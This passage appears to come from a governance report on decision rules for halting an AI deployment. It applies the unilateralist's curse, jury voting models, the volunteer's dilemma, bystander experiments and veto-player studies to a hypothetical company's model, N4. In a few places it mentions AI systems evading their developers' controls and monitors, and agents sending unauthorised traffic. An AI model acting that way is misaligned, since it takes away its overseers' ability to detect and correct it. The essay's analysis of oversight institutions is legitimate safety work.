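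### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several parties can act alone, the one with the most extreme estimate decides for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It cites Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

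"The Unilateralist's Curse" models a group of *N* people who all want what is best for everyone and are considering an action with true value *V*. Each sees *V* plus a random error that is zero on average, and acts if the result is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability of an error no greater than *x*, the probability that at least one person acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. Suppose *V* is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would act about 16 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one person acts rises to about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five.

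The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one person can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A veto may reflect national interests or a different estimate of what the resolution would achieve.

For AI, which error is more likely depends on the decision rule. If any one of several parties can release a model alone, the most optimistic party decides, and unsafe releases become too common. If all must consent, the most pessimistic party decides, and safe models stay unreleased. If any body can order a halt, the most alarmed one decides, which is why the example above produced false stops in 27.1 per cent of safe cases. If all must agree to a halt, the least alarmed body can block it.

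Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The parties can share their evidence, although this may take too long or fail to produce agreement. They can hold a majority vote, which in the five-person model does almost as well as knowing the true value. Or each can require stronger evidence before acting alone. In a version of the model where the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone decision maker should act on any positive estimate. The threshold should rise to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four.

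Each of Northmoor's three bodies could apply this advice by asking how likely the danger is, given that neither of the others has ordered a halt. If each then required stronger evidence before ordering one, so that it recognised 60 per cent of dangers and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of safe cases, a rule letting any one body stop N4 would catch 93.6 per cent of dangers and halt 8.7 per cent of safe models. But the others' silence is evidence of safety only if they have seen the log, and each body might be waiting for another to act.

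Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that unilateral action has often done good, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of unilateral action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the pressure to conform is still strong, because dissenters risk lawsuits, lost funding and missed promotions.

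That pressure would strengthen the case for letting any single body stop a model. If fear of reprisals reduced each body's chance of reporting a real danger from 0.8 to 0.5, requiring unanimity would stop only 12.5 per cent of dangers and requiring a two-thirds majority would stop 50 per cent, but letting any one body act would still stop 87.5 per cent. Majorities can also mislead. A comment on the post describes a hypothetical population in which 90 per cent take their opinion from one guru, while the rest follow many different teachers and all reach the opposite view. The minority may then have more independent evidence.

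Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but argues that existing institutions often limit the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule can reasonably pass it on despite a hint of side effects, because later trials are designed to detect them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society lacks such protections because the harm is extreme but unlikely, regulation is weak or the technology is new, and he put future AI in all three categories. Scarce data also make estimates vary more. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors in the five-person example to 2 would raise the chance of a harmful action from 58 to 84 per cent.

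### Five independent companies

Sah and Stiglitz note that an economy with many firms resembles a polyarchy of hierarchies. Each firm may require several internal approvals, but no firm needs another's consent. The AI industry has a similar structure wherever no outside body must approve releases.

Suppose five companies each develop an unsafe model, and each requires three independent approvals before release. One company releases its model with probability 0.008, so the chance that at least one does is

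1 − (1 − 0.008)^5 = 0.039, or 3.9 per cent.

If a single reviewer decides in each company, the figure is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2 per cent. The unilateralist's curse concerns one shared project, while these companies are deciding about five different models, but the arithmetic is the same. Internal vetoes therefore reduce the risk considerably, even though no company can stop another.

The protection is fragile, however. If one of the five companies replaced its three approvals with a single reviewer, the overall risk would rise from 3.9 to 22.5 per cent. If all five kept three reviewers, but the reviewers within each company shared a single judgement half the time, the risk would rise to 42.3 per cent. The risk also accumulates over time. If the five companies produced 50 unsafe models between them over several years, even three independent approvals for each would leave a 33 per cent chance of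 at least one unsafe release.

Society loses less from strict approval when there are several companies. If five companies each develop a safe model, requiring three approvals blocks 27.1 per cent of such models on average, but the chance that at least one reaches the public is 99.9 per cent. A company whose safe model is blocked still bears a loss, and may see competitors earning money from theirs. *Democratising AI (2023)* argues that fierce competition and large financial incentives are likely to make developers' decisions rash. If competition raised each reviewer's chance of passing an unsafe model from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance that at least one of five unsafe models is released would rise from 3.9 to 28.2 per cent.

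### Costs, delay and reversibility

The best voting rule depends on how often dangers occur and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the stopping example, an alarm from one body multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8/0.1, or 8. Silence from one body multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If one warning in ten is real, the odds start at 1 to 9. One alarm and two silences then reduce the probability of danger to about 4 per cent, while two alarms and one silence raise it to about 61 per cent.

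Letting any one body stop N4 is therefore the best of the three rules if a missed stop does more than about 23 times as much harm as a false one. A two-thirds majority is best between 0.63 and 23 times, and requiring all three bodies to agree is best below 0.63. If half of all warnings were real, the threshold of 23 would fall to about 2.5.

Sah and Stiglitz give the general condition for approving a project, and a halt can be treated as a project. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that a member approves a good project and a bad one, with *q* = *p*₁/*p*₂ and *r* = (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂). Then *k* approvals out of *n* justify going ahead if *q*^*k* *r*^(*n*−*k*) is at least *β*, where *β* is the odds that a project is bad, multiplied by the loss from a bad project and divided by the gain from a good one. The best rule requires the smallest *k* that meets this condition.

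Unanimous approval is weaker evidence of safety when reviewers share a judgement. Suppose one unreleased model in ten is unsafe. If three reviewers judge independently, their unanimous approval justifies release unless releasing an unsafe model is more than about 820 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If they share a judgement half the time, that limit falls to about 70. Northmoor would then need evidence beyond the three approvals to release a model whose failure would be 200 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

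A quick and reliable restart procedure strengthens the case for letting any one body order a stop, because it reduces the harm of a false stop. Suppose a missed stop does as much harm as 100 days without N4, and one warning in ten is real. If a false stop lasts ten days, a missed stop is ten times as harmful, and a two-thirds majority is the best rule. If Northmoor can correct a false stop in two days, a missed stop is 50 times as harmful, and any one body should be able to order a stop.

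Northmoor could also set different rules for short and long halts. Any of the three bodies could stop N4 for a day, but the halt would continue after that only if two of them supported it. If nobody changed their mind, N4 would stop for at least a day in 99.2 per cent of dangerous cases and 27.1 per cent of safe ones. The halt would continue beyond that day in 89.6 per cent of dangerous cases and 2.8 per cent of safe ones. In the other 9.6 per cent of dangerous cases where N4 had stopped, it would resume after a day unless the investigation found something new. Northmoor could not reconsider a release of N5's weights in this way, because it could not recall them. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as milder for reversible actions, although harm can occur before anybody notices the mistake.

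Delay can matter as much as the voting rule. A committee's members can review the evidence at the same time, while the levels of a hierarchy review it one after another. If each body needs four hours, a halt that requires three approvals in sequence takes twelve. If the danger is real and any one body can stop N4, the first to review it will usually do so after four hours, and the average number of reviews is 1.24. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that delays are most harmful in a hierarchy and least harmful in a committee whose members work simultaneously, provided that discussion does not take long.

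Reviewers may also adjust their standards to the rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that when each unit sets its own standard to maximise profit, units in a hierarchy are less strict than those in a polyarchy because they know that someone else will check the project. In one of their examples, where bad projects were common enough, the best two-level hierarchy had one lenient level that passed every good project and some bad ones, and one strict level that rejected every bad project and some good ones. At Northmoor, if three reviewers each passed unsafe models with probability 0.6 because they trusted the others to catch problems, they would approve 21.6 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent for one careful reviewer with sole responsibility.

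## Laboratory experiments and crisis exercises

The error models assume that each body votes as its own evidence suggests. Economists have tested that assumption by giving groups of people private evidence and a voting rule, and psychologists have staged emergencies to see who raises the alarm. None of the experiments described here involved an AI system, so applying their results to a pause relies on analogy.

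### Voting against one's own evidence

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a unanimity rule can give jurors a reason to disregard the evidence they have seen. Because a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt should therefore assume that they have, and their votes may outweigh her doubts. But if every juror reasons this way, a vote to convict becomes weaker evidence of guilt, so in equilibrium doubtful jurors vote to convict only some of the time.

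The same reasoning applies to Northmoor if its three bodies must all agree to halt N4. Take the earlier error rates (0.8 for recognising a real danger, 0.1 for a false alarm), with one warning in ten real, and suppose that a missed stop does ten times as much harm as a false one. If a body sees no danger but the other two do, danger is still more likely than not, so it should vote for a halt anyway. Once all three bodies reason like this, each one that sees no danger votes to halt with a probability *σ* that satisfies

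(1/9) × (0.2/0.9) × [(0.8 + 0.2*σ*)/(0.1 + 0.9*σ*)]² = 1/10.

The left side is the odds of danger as judged by a body that saw no danger itself but whose vote would be decisive. The right side is the odds at which a halt becomes worthwhile. The solution is *σ* = 0.37.

| Rule for stopping and behaviour | Real dangers stopped | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree, and each votes on its own evidence | 51.2% | 0.1% |
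| All three must agree, and they vote strategically | 66.8% | 8.2% |
| Two of three must agree | 89.6% | 2.8% |

Strategic voting makes a unanimous halt easier to obtain, but the group still goes ahead in a third of the cases where the danger is real, and it halts when there is no danger more often than under a two-thirds majority. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise concluded that unanimity can produce more of both errors than a majority rule in juries. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes that Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the prediction also holds when jurors vote one after another, so voting in turn would not remove the problem.

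Requiring unanimous approval for a release can have the same weakness. A reviewer who finds a fault in N5 might still approve it because her vote matters only if her two colleagues have found it safe. With the earlier error rates, and an unsafe release ten times as bad as a blocked safe one, strategic voting raises unsafe releases from 0.8 to 2.9 per cent. But if an unsafe release is more than about 23 times as bad as a blocked safe one, a worried reviewer does best to refuse even when both colleagues approve.

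Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the argument on groups of three and six. Two jars stood for guilt and innocence, and participants had to identify which one the experimenters had chosen. Each participant saw one ball from the chosen jar, and its colour indicated the correct jar 70 per cent of the time. Some groups decided by majority and others needed unanimity to "convict". Some groups held a straw poll before voting.

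The theory predicts that, under unanimity and without a straw poll, people whose ball indicated innocence will vote to convict 31 per cent of the time in groups of three and 65 per cent in groups of six. The observed rates were 36 and 48 per cent, so many participants did vote against their own evidence, though less often than predicted in the larger groups.

That shortfall has a large effect on group decisions. If groups of six had behaved as predicted, they would have convicted 19 per cent of innocent defendants and failed to convict 49 per cent of guilty ones. Changing only the 65 per cent to 48 moves those figures to about 7 and 64 per cent. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. This may reassure lawyers, since criminal courts most want to avoid wrongful convictions.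 For N4, however, a failure to convict corresponds to a missed stop, and unanimity remains a poor rule for preventing missed stops.

### Talking before the vote

Real jurors can talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) added communication and mistrials to the model and found a better case for unanimity. Jurors who want the same result have no reason to hide what they know in a straw poll, so they can share their evidence and vote on all of it. If Northmoor's three bodies reported honestly and weighed the two kinds of harm alike, they would halt N4 whenever two of them saw danger, whatever the formal rule. They would then stop 89.6 per cent of real dangers, compared with 66.8 per cent when they vote strategically without talking.

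The mistrial is harder to apply to Northmoor. A hung jury does not acquit the defendant, and prosecutors may retry the case, but N4 keeps running when Northmoor's bodies cannot agree on a halt. Northmoor could follow the courts more closely by suspending N4's purchasing powers until a second review.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, had groups of nine vote by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, and let some groups exchange messages first. In groups that could not communicate, the rules led to clearly different outcomes, broadly as theory predicts. Communication reduced those differences and improved the groups' decisions. Participants mostly told each other what they had seen, and decisions also improved in groups where some members stood to gain from a different result.

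This is the best experimental evidence that the number of required votes matters less than veto-player theory implies, but sharing evidence was easy in the experiment because a participant could convey all of hers by naming a colour. Northmoor's logs are harder to summarise, and the company's lawyers may not want a regulator to see them. The voting rule may also affect how much people talk. In Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says that unanimity does not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought.

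### When any one body can act

If any one body can halt N4, the bodies don't need to agree, but one of them still has to act. The body that orders the halt may face lawsuits, angry hospitals and blame for a false alarm, while everyone benefits from the halt if the danger was real. Each body would therefore prefer that another give the order.

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed this situation as a game. Each of *N* players receives a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts pays a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A player who acts is sure to end up with *b* − *c*. A player who waits receives *b* only if someone else acts. If every player acts with probability *p*, the chance that none of the other *N* − 1 players acts is (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1). In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, acting and waiting are equally attractive:

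*b* − *c* = *b*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1)].

It follows that (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, and the chance that nobody at all acts is

(1 − *p*)^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

Suppose a player who acts gives up a quarter of the benefit. A player alone would always act. With two players, each acts 75 per cent of the time, and nobody acts in 6.25 per cent of cases. With five, each acts only 29 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 17.7 per cent. That chance approaches 25 per cent as the group grows. In this model, giving more bodies the power to stop makes it more likely that none of them will use it, even though they all know that the danger is real.

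Reducing what a body loses by acting makes it considerably more likely that at least one will act. If legal protection cut that loss from 25 to 5 per cent of the benefit, the chance that none of five bodies acted would fall from 17.7 to 2.4 per cent. Making one named body responsible for acting first would also help, because players who decide simultaneously, without talking, cannot choose who should act. The game also has equilibria in which exactly one player acts and the rest rely on it, and naming a body would let the players reach one of these.

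### Bystanders

Psychologists had begun studying the problem two decades before Diekmann, after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers claimed that almost forty neighbours had watched without calling the police. Later research found no evidence of so many passive witnesses, but the story had already prompted many experiments.

In the best-known bystander experiment, by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One of the other participants, whose voice was a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Among students who believed that only they could hear it, 85 per cent sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were. The average response time was 52 seconds for students who thought they were the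 only listener and 166 seconds for those who thought there were four others.

These figures do not show that a victim is worse off with more witnesses. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) points out in *Yes, I'll do it* that every group contained only one real participant, so the experiment could not measure how often a whole group would fail to respond. If witnesses decide independently, the chance that at least one seeks help is 85 per cent with one witness, 86 per cent with two and 84 per cent with five, even though individual willingness fell by almost two-thirds between one witness and five.

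Groups did worse in a companion experiment, in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a waiting room through a vent. Of the people waiting alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three real participants waited together, somebody reported it in only 38 per cent of groups. If each person had independently had a 75 per cent chance of reporting it, somebody would have done so in 98 per cent of groups. Unlike the students on the intercom, the people in the waiting room could see one another, and each may have taken the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless. A board that sees the regulator doing nothing about N4 could make the same mistake.

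### Larger groups and real money

Economists have studied the same incentives without an emergency. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play Diekmann's game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The predictions below come from Diekmann's formula.

| Group size and cost | Individuals volunteering, predicted | Observed | Groups with a volunteer, predicted | Observed |
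|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, €5 | 29% | 31% | 65% | 67% |
| 3 people, €8 | 11% | 20% | 28% | 41% |
| 15 people, €5 | 5% | 20% | 52% | 100% |
| 15 people, €8 | 2% | 11% | 21% | 100% |

Groups of 15 or more did far better than predicted. All twelve groups of 15 had a volunteer, as did the four larger groups. Individuals volunteered about as often in groups of 39 or 100 as in groups of 15, although the theory predicts that almost nobody would. The higher cost discouraged volunteers only in groups of three.

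Several people in each large group paid to volunteer when one would have been enough. Even so, when volunteering cost €5, groups of 15 earned 93 per cent of the maximum possible, compared with 61 per cent for groups of three. Duplicate volunteers would matter even less in Northmoor's case, because a second stop order does little harm once N4 is off.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found a similar contradiction in groups of 2 to 12 that played the game twenty times. Individuals volunteered less often as groups grew, as the theory predicts, but outcomes in which nobody volunteered became rarer, when they should have become more common. Goeree and colleagues explain this by adding random variation to the model, so that people sometimes volunteer even when strict calculation favours waiting. If everyone had just a 5 per cent chance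 of volunteering in this way, there would be at least one volunteer in 10 per cent of pairs and 46 per cent of groups of twelve.

Motives outside the game may also contribute. *Let George Do It* describes an experiment in which all but one member of each group of two to eight received $10. It was designed to classify people by their reasons for helping the member who didn't. Some officials might likewise want to be the person who acts.

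Judging by these experiments, giving more bodies the power to stop a deployment probably raises the chance that one of them uses it, at least when the danger is clear. That condition matters because volunteering in Diekmann's game is never a mistake, so the experiments leave out false stops. The unpredictable person who rescues a group of fifteen would also halt a safe model because of a software fault.

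The experiments also reveal more about whether people act than about how soon. Kopányi-Peuker summarises an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make a costly investment that benefited all three. About 84 per cent of groups succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those the investment came in the last moments. The players could see the deadline, but there is no visible deadline when an AI model is evading its developer's controls. Three bodies that each wait for another to act could use up the time in which a halt would help. An earlier experiment by Otsubo and Rapoport (2008) is more encouraging, because members of groups of nine volunteered sooner than theory predicted.

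Some rules require more than one person to act, but not everyone. Murnighan and colleagues (1993) asked students about hypothetical cases of this kind and found that, for a given group size, they were more willing to volunteer when more volunteers were needed. Requiring two of five bodies to support a halt, rather than one, might therefore make each body's members feel more responsible, although the students had no money at stake.

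### Exercises on AI crises

Crisis exercises resemble the real decision more closely than laboratory experiments do. RAND, an American research institute, has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual work). Participants play senior US officials on the Principals Committee of the National Security Council. In a scenario named Robot Insurgency, they face cyberattacks that may come from AI systems outside human control. The right response depends heavily on who or what is behind the attacks, because one that makes sense against a foreign government could be useless against a rogue program.

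The Principals Committee advises the president, who makes the decision. Its members can argue for shutting down a model, but none can veto the decision. The exercise can show what senior officials would want to know in the first hours of a crisis, but not whether a company's board or an allied government would agree to their recommendations.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition in AI, teams play governments and technology companies over several rounds while facilitators introduce new capabilities and crises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They report that racing between the teams was destabilising, and that teams often reached international agreements but found it hard to keep them robust. No team can order all its rivals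 to stop, so a general pause needs the consent of every leading developer or of the government that controls it. This resembles the veto-player model, with continued development as the default.

Neither exercise varied the number of decision-makers. To isolate its effect, organisers would have to give many teams the same warning about the same model and assign the voting rule at random. If a unanimity rule stopped 51 per cent of real dangers and a two-thirds majority stopped 90 per cent, as in the earlier example, an experiment would need about 21 teams under each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The total of 42 teams is close to the number of games Intelligence Rising ran in four years. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more teams.

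### From students to directors and officials

The student experiments are most useful for showing that a mechanism exists. Between a third and a half of the people in the jar experiment voted against evidence they had just seen because of the voting rule alone, even though they had no boss to please or shares to protect. Directors may do this less often, because they understand the stakes, or more often, because a lone objector has to face the same colleagues next month. The percentages are therefore not a sound basis for forecasting how a board will vote.

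Small stakes probably make stopping look easier than it is. A volunteer in Amsterdam lost at most €8, in a game with anonymous strangers and no later consequences. A chief executive who halts N4 by mistake could lose customers and her job. She may lose more by acting than she personally gains from preventing harm, in which case she has no reason to act. Diekmann's game excludes this possibility by assuming *c* is smaller than *b*. On the other hand, directors and regulators have assigned duties, unlike bystanders and students, and a regulator who ignored a clear warning could expect an inquiry.

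Role-players have the opposite problem with attention, because they know a crisis is coming and have set aside the day for it. Northmoor's engineer found the gap in the log during ordinary work, and the first difficulty would be persuading anyone to treat it as a crisis. OpenAI also needed time to recognise the significance of its agents' unauthorised traffic. An exercise could reproduce this delay by hiding the warning among routine business, and the organisers could record how long each body took to notice it before any vote.

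## Statistical studies of divided government in crises

Countries differ in how many parties must consent to a policy change. When a financial panic or an epidemic strikes many countries at once, researchers can compare how their governments respond. The officials in these comparisons faced real losses, unlike the students and role-players in the experiments.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

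A dispute about who should pay can delay a decision everyone considers necessary. After the First World War, French politicians accepted that the government had to reduce its deficit. Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, while Socialists wanted a levy on capital and a more progressive income tax. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board, and both sides opposed it. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose sharply and investors moved their money abroad.

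In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) explain such episodes as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. In their model, a fall in tax revenue leaves the government with a growing debt. Until two rival groups agree on a reform, the government covers part of its spending by damaging means such as inflation, which hurt both groups. Either group can end the crisis by conceding, but the one that concedes pays the larger share of the new taxes. Each group knows how much the delay hurts its own members but can only guess how much it hurts the other.

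Suppose Northmoor and the national government agree that N4 must stop, and that giving the hospitals another way to order supplies will cost $100 million. Whoever gives in first pays $80 million and the other pays $20 million, so holding out successfully saves $60 million. If a day of delay costs each side $3 million, each keeps waiting as long as it sees more than a 5 per cent chance that the other will give in that day. If the split were $55 million to $45 million, holding out would save only $10 million, and each side would need to see more than a 30 per cent chance to keep waiting.

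In Alesina and Drazen's model, a group concedes when

*h*(2*α* − 1) = *rγ*(*θ* + 1/2 − *α*).

Here *h* is the rate at which the group expects its rival to concede, *α* is the share of the new taxes that the loser pays, and *r* is the interest rate. Before the reform, damaging taxes cover a share *γ* of government spending, and *θ* is the group's own loss from each unit of those taxes. The left side is the gain from waiting a moment longer, and the right side is the loss.

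If the two groups would share the burden equally, they settle at once, and the more unequal the split, the longer they are likely to wait. Anything that makes the delay more bearable, such as linking incomes to inflation, also prolongs it. A single decision-maker who was going to bear the burden anyway would act immediately, as would the more vulnerable of two groups if both knew which one it was.

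When *θ* + 1/2 is less than *α*, a group loses less by waiting than by conceding, so it never concedes. Alesina and Drazen suggest that France in the 1930s was in this position. Its deficits did not cause high inflation, and the dispute was still unresolved when the Second World War began. An AI model that evades its monitors but does its ordinary work well could produce a similar stalemate, because nobody would suffer much until it caused serious harm.

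Alesina and Drazen infer that countries stabilise sooner when their institutions make it harder for groups to veto a programme. Britain, where the Conservatives were dominant, closed its post-war deficit quickly. Germany ended its inflation in November 1923, after an Enabling Act let the government adopt fiscal measures by decree. These cases motivated their model, so they are not an independent test of it.

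### Too few and too many

The war of attrition explains why divided governments may act late, but unchecked governments can also handle a crisis badly. MacIntyre (2001), in *Institutions and Investors*, compared four countries in the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. He counted the actors with formal power to block legislation and ignored protesters, business groups and the military, however influential.

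| Country | Veto players | Government response | Fall in investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | At least six coalition parties | Repeatedly blocked | Severe |
| Philippines | President and two legislative chambers | Slow but fairly steady | Least severe |
| Malaysia | One, the leadership of the ruling party | Fast, with several reversals | Severe |
| Indonesia | One, President Suharto | Fastest, with the wildest reversals | Most severe |

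In March 1997 Thailand's finance minister and central bank governor gave ten weak finance companies sixty days to raise more capital. Senior members of the government had interests in some of the companies and prevented the officials from enforcing the deadline. In June a new finance minister suspended sixteen companies, but the second-largest coalition party stopped the government from closing them or forcing them to merge. The central bank kept lending to them, and by late July, when the currency had already collapsed, it had lent 430 billion baht, about a tenth of Thailand's annual output.

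Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, faced no such obstruction. He banned short-selling of leading shares in late August 1997 and lifted the ban in early September. In December his finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, cut the budget by 18 per cent. By mid-1998 Mahathir was loosening policy again. He then imposed currency controls and dismissed Anwar.

Indonesia at first won praise for its speed. It froze government spending for two weeks, postponed large building projects and closed sixteen banks. Suharto then revived fifteen projects that the government had postponed or placed under review, and his son, whose bank was among those closed, took over another. The central bank withdrew money from the banking system, then put it back in to rescue failing banks. The currency lost 54 per cent of its value by the end of 1997.

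MacIntyre concluded that the risk to investors follows a U-shaped curve and is lowest at an intermediate number of veto players. With very few veto players, investors cannot trust a policy to last, and with very many, they cannot expect a necessary change to happen.

Four countries are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and MacIntyre acknowledges that such a small sample cannot strongly demonstrate anything. Thailand, the only case with many veto players, also entered the crisis with a current-account deficit of about 8 per cent of national output and heavy short-term foreign debt, while Philippine firms had borrowed less abroad. Indonesia did much worse than Malaysia although each had one veto player, so the number alone does not explain the difference. MacIntyre attributes it partly to Mahathir's need to keep his party's support, a constraint that Suharto did not face.

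### A larger test of the U-shape

In *Political influences on the costs of banking crises in emerging market economies*, Angkinand and Willett (2008) tested MacIntyre's idea on banking crises in 27 countries. They estimated each crisis's cost by comparing economic output with its earlier trend. They measured constraints on government with a count of checks and balances and, separately, an index of political constraints. They controlled for factors such as income, earlier growth and the expansion of credit.

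A squared term in their equation allows the effect of an extra veto player to change direction. With the count of checks, written *v*, the part of the predicted loss that depends on veto players is

−61.212*v* + 9.032*v*².

Going from one veto player to two reduces the predicted loss by about 34 points on the study's scale, and adding a third reduces it by another 16. A fourth veto player increases the loss by 2 points, and a fifth increases it by another 20. The predicted loss is lowest at about 3.4 veto players (61.212/(2 × 9.032)), close to the three that MacIntyre counted in the Philippines.

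That figure should not guide the design of an AI regulator. Angkinand and Willett obtained weaker results with the index of constraints. In one version of the analysis, its linear term was significant only at the 10 per cent level (*p* = 0.093), and its squared term was not significant at that level (*p* = 0.126). They also report that an earlier study by Falaschetti placed the favourable middle range between 4 and 12 on the same count of checks.

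A squared term can also produce an apparent turning point when the benefit of extra checks only levels off. Angkinand and Willett cite work by Stasavage that fits private investment to a curve that rises ever more slowly but never turns down. The two arms of a U depend on countries with very few or very many checks, and a sample of 27 countries is unlikely to contain many of either. The estimated losses are uncertain too, because rapid growth in several Asian economies might have slowed even without a crisis.

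In a student thesis, *Political Determinants of the Depth of Banking Crises*, Winkler (2006) analysed 47 crises between 1980 and 2002. He found that the effect of veto players varied with a country's level of democracy and the size of its banking sector. He argued that veto players who answer to voters make it less profitable for banks to seek favours, so adding such players can improve the response. His results also depended on how he estimated the output each country would have had without a crisis.

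If Winkler is right about the mechanism, the interests of an additional body matter more than the number of bodies. A second regulator with no commercial tie to Northmoor might make it harder for the company to lobby against a halt, but a second committee of its investors probably would not.

### Changing course and keeping to it

In *The Institutional Determinants of Economic Policy Outcomes* (2001), the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins distinguish decisiveness, a state's ability to enact and carry out policy changes, from resoluteness, its ability to commit to a policy once adopted. As the effective number of vetoes rises, a state becomes more resolute and less decisive. The effective number depends on the veto holders' goals as well as their formal powers, since a president and a legislature that want the same thing will seldom block each other.

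A pause needs to start promptly and last until the problem has been investigated. If Northmoor's chief executive can halt and restart N4 alone, she may stop it on Monday and, under pressure from customers, restart it on Wednesday before anybody has explained the gap in the log. If five bodies must agree to a halt or a restart, a halt would probably last until the investigation was finished, but it might come too late.

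Cox and McCubbins's trade-off applies when adopting a policy and abandoning it require the same consent. Northmoor could avoid the trade-off by letting any one body halt N4 but requiring several to agree to restart it.

Dispersed authority can also protect the power to halt an AI system. MacIntyre notes that politicians find it harder to overrule or capture an independent central bank where many veto players must agree. The same could apply to an AI regulator. One official might be able to halt N4 within an hour, while a developer that wanted to abolish her office would have to persuade a president and two legislative chambers, the same agreement needed to create it.

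### Orders during the COVID-19 pandemic

Lockdowns resemble an AI pause more closely than bank reforms do. Many governments ordered them under emergency powers, at great economic cost, before they knew how dangerous the virus was. *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns* found that democracies introduced lockdowns faster than autocracies did across 188 countries, the opposite of what we would expect if political constraints slowed such orders. The personal characteristics of leaders mattered little.

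Democracy is a poor proxy for the number of veto players, however. Democratic leaders may have acted sooner because they feared voters or because the press reported deaths more openly, not because more people had to consent. Countries that the virus reached later also had more warning, so comparisons of speed depend partly on the date from which each researcher measures the response.

Federal systems provide a closer test of divided authority, and the findings conflict. According to a press release on Newswise, a group led by Olga Shvetsova compared the United States with the United Kingdom and concluded that federalism can help protect citizens even when national leaders discourage a rapid response. American governors could order restrictions without waiting for the president, which made them additional holders of stop power within their own states but did not make them veto players over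 a national decision.

Shafi and Mallinson, in *Policy performance in crisis*, reached a less favourable conclusion from data on 80 countries. Countries with greater regional authority tended to perform worse, measured by cases and deaths in 2020. Both findings could be correct, because a region can act quickly and still receive infections from a neighbour that does not. Similarly, one government could halt N4 on servers in its territory while copies continued to run elsewhere. Deaths also depend on the age and health of the population, so they are an indirect measure of how well governments made decisions.

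Research on Europe's first wave of COVID-19 found little systematic connection between checks on government and the speed or severity of restrictions. Governments were all alarmed and watching one another, so the common threat may have mattered more than their institutional differences. This is consistent with the veto-player model, in which players whose preferences converge can agree quickly however many there are.

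### Counting veto players and identifying causes

Counting veto players requires judgement. Malaysia's ruling coalition contained more than a dozen parties, but MacIntyre treated it as one veto player because the largest party controlled the important posts and helped to finance the others. Thailand's parties also had few ideological differences, yet he counted each one because they competed for public spending and could bring down the government. Both decisions are reasonable, but if he had counted Malaysia's parties separately, Malaysia would have had a high count like Thailand's, and its rapid reversals would not have fitted the theory. He also made these decisions after the crisis, knowing how each country had fared.

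A country's constitution does not reliably show who could close its schools or restrict travel during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kleider and Toubeau (2024), in *Evaluating Territorial Authority over Policy Responses to the Crisis*, therefore developed a separate measure of who held authority over pandemic policy in 13 democracies. A study of AI pauses would need similar detail about who can block a release, order a halt or permit a restart.

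A crisis may also change the number of veto players by splitting a coalition or bringing down a government, as happened in Thailand in November 1997. Chwieroth and Walter (2015) studied 100 democracies between 1831 and 2011 and found that constraints from veto players influenced how severely voters punished governing parties after banking crises. A researcher who counts veto players late in a crisis may therefore be measuring an effect of the crisis.

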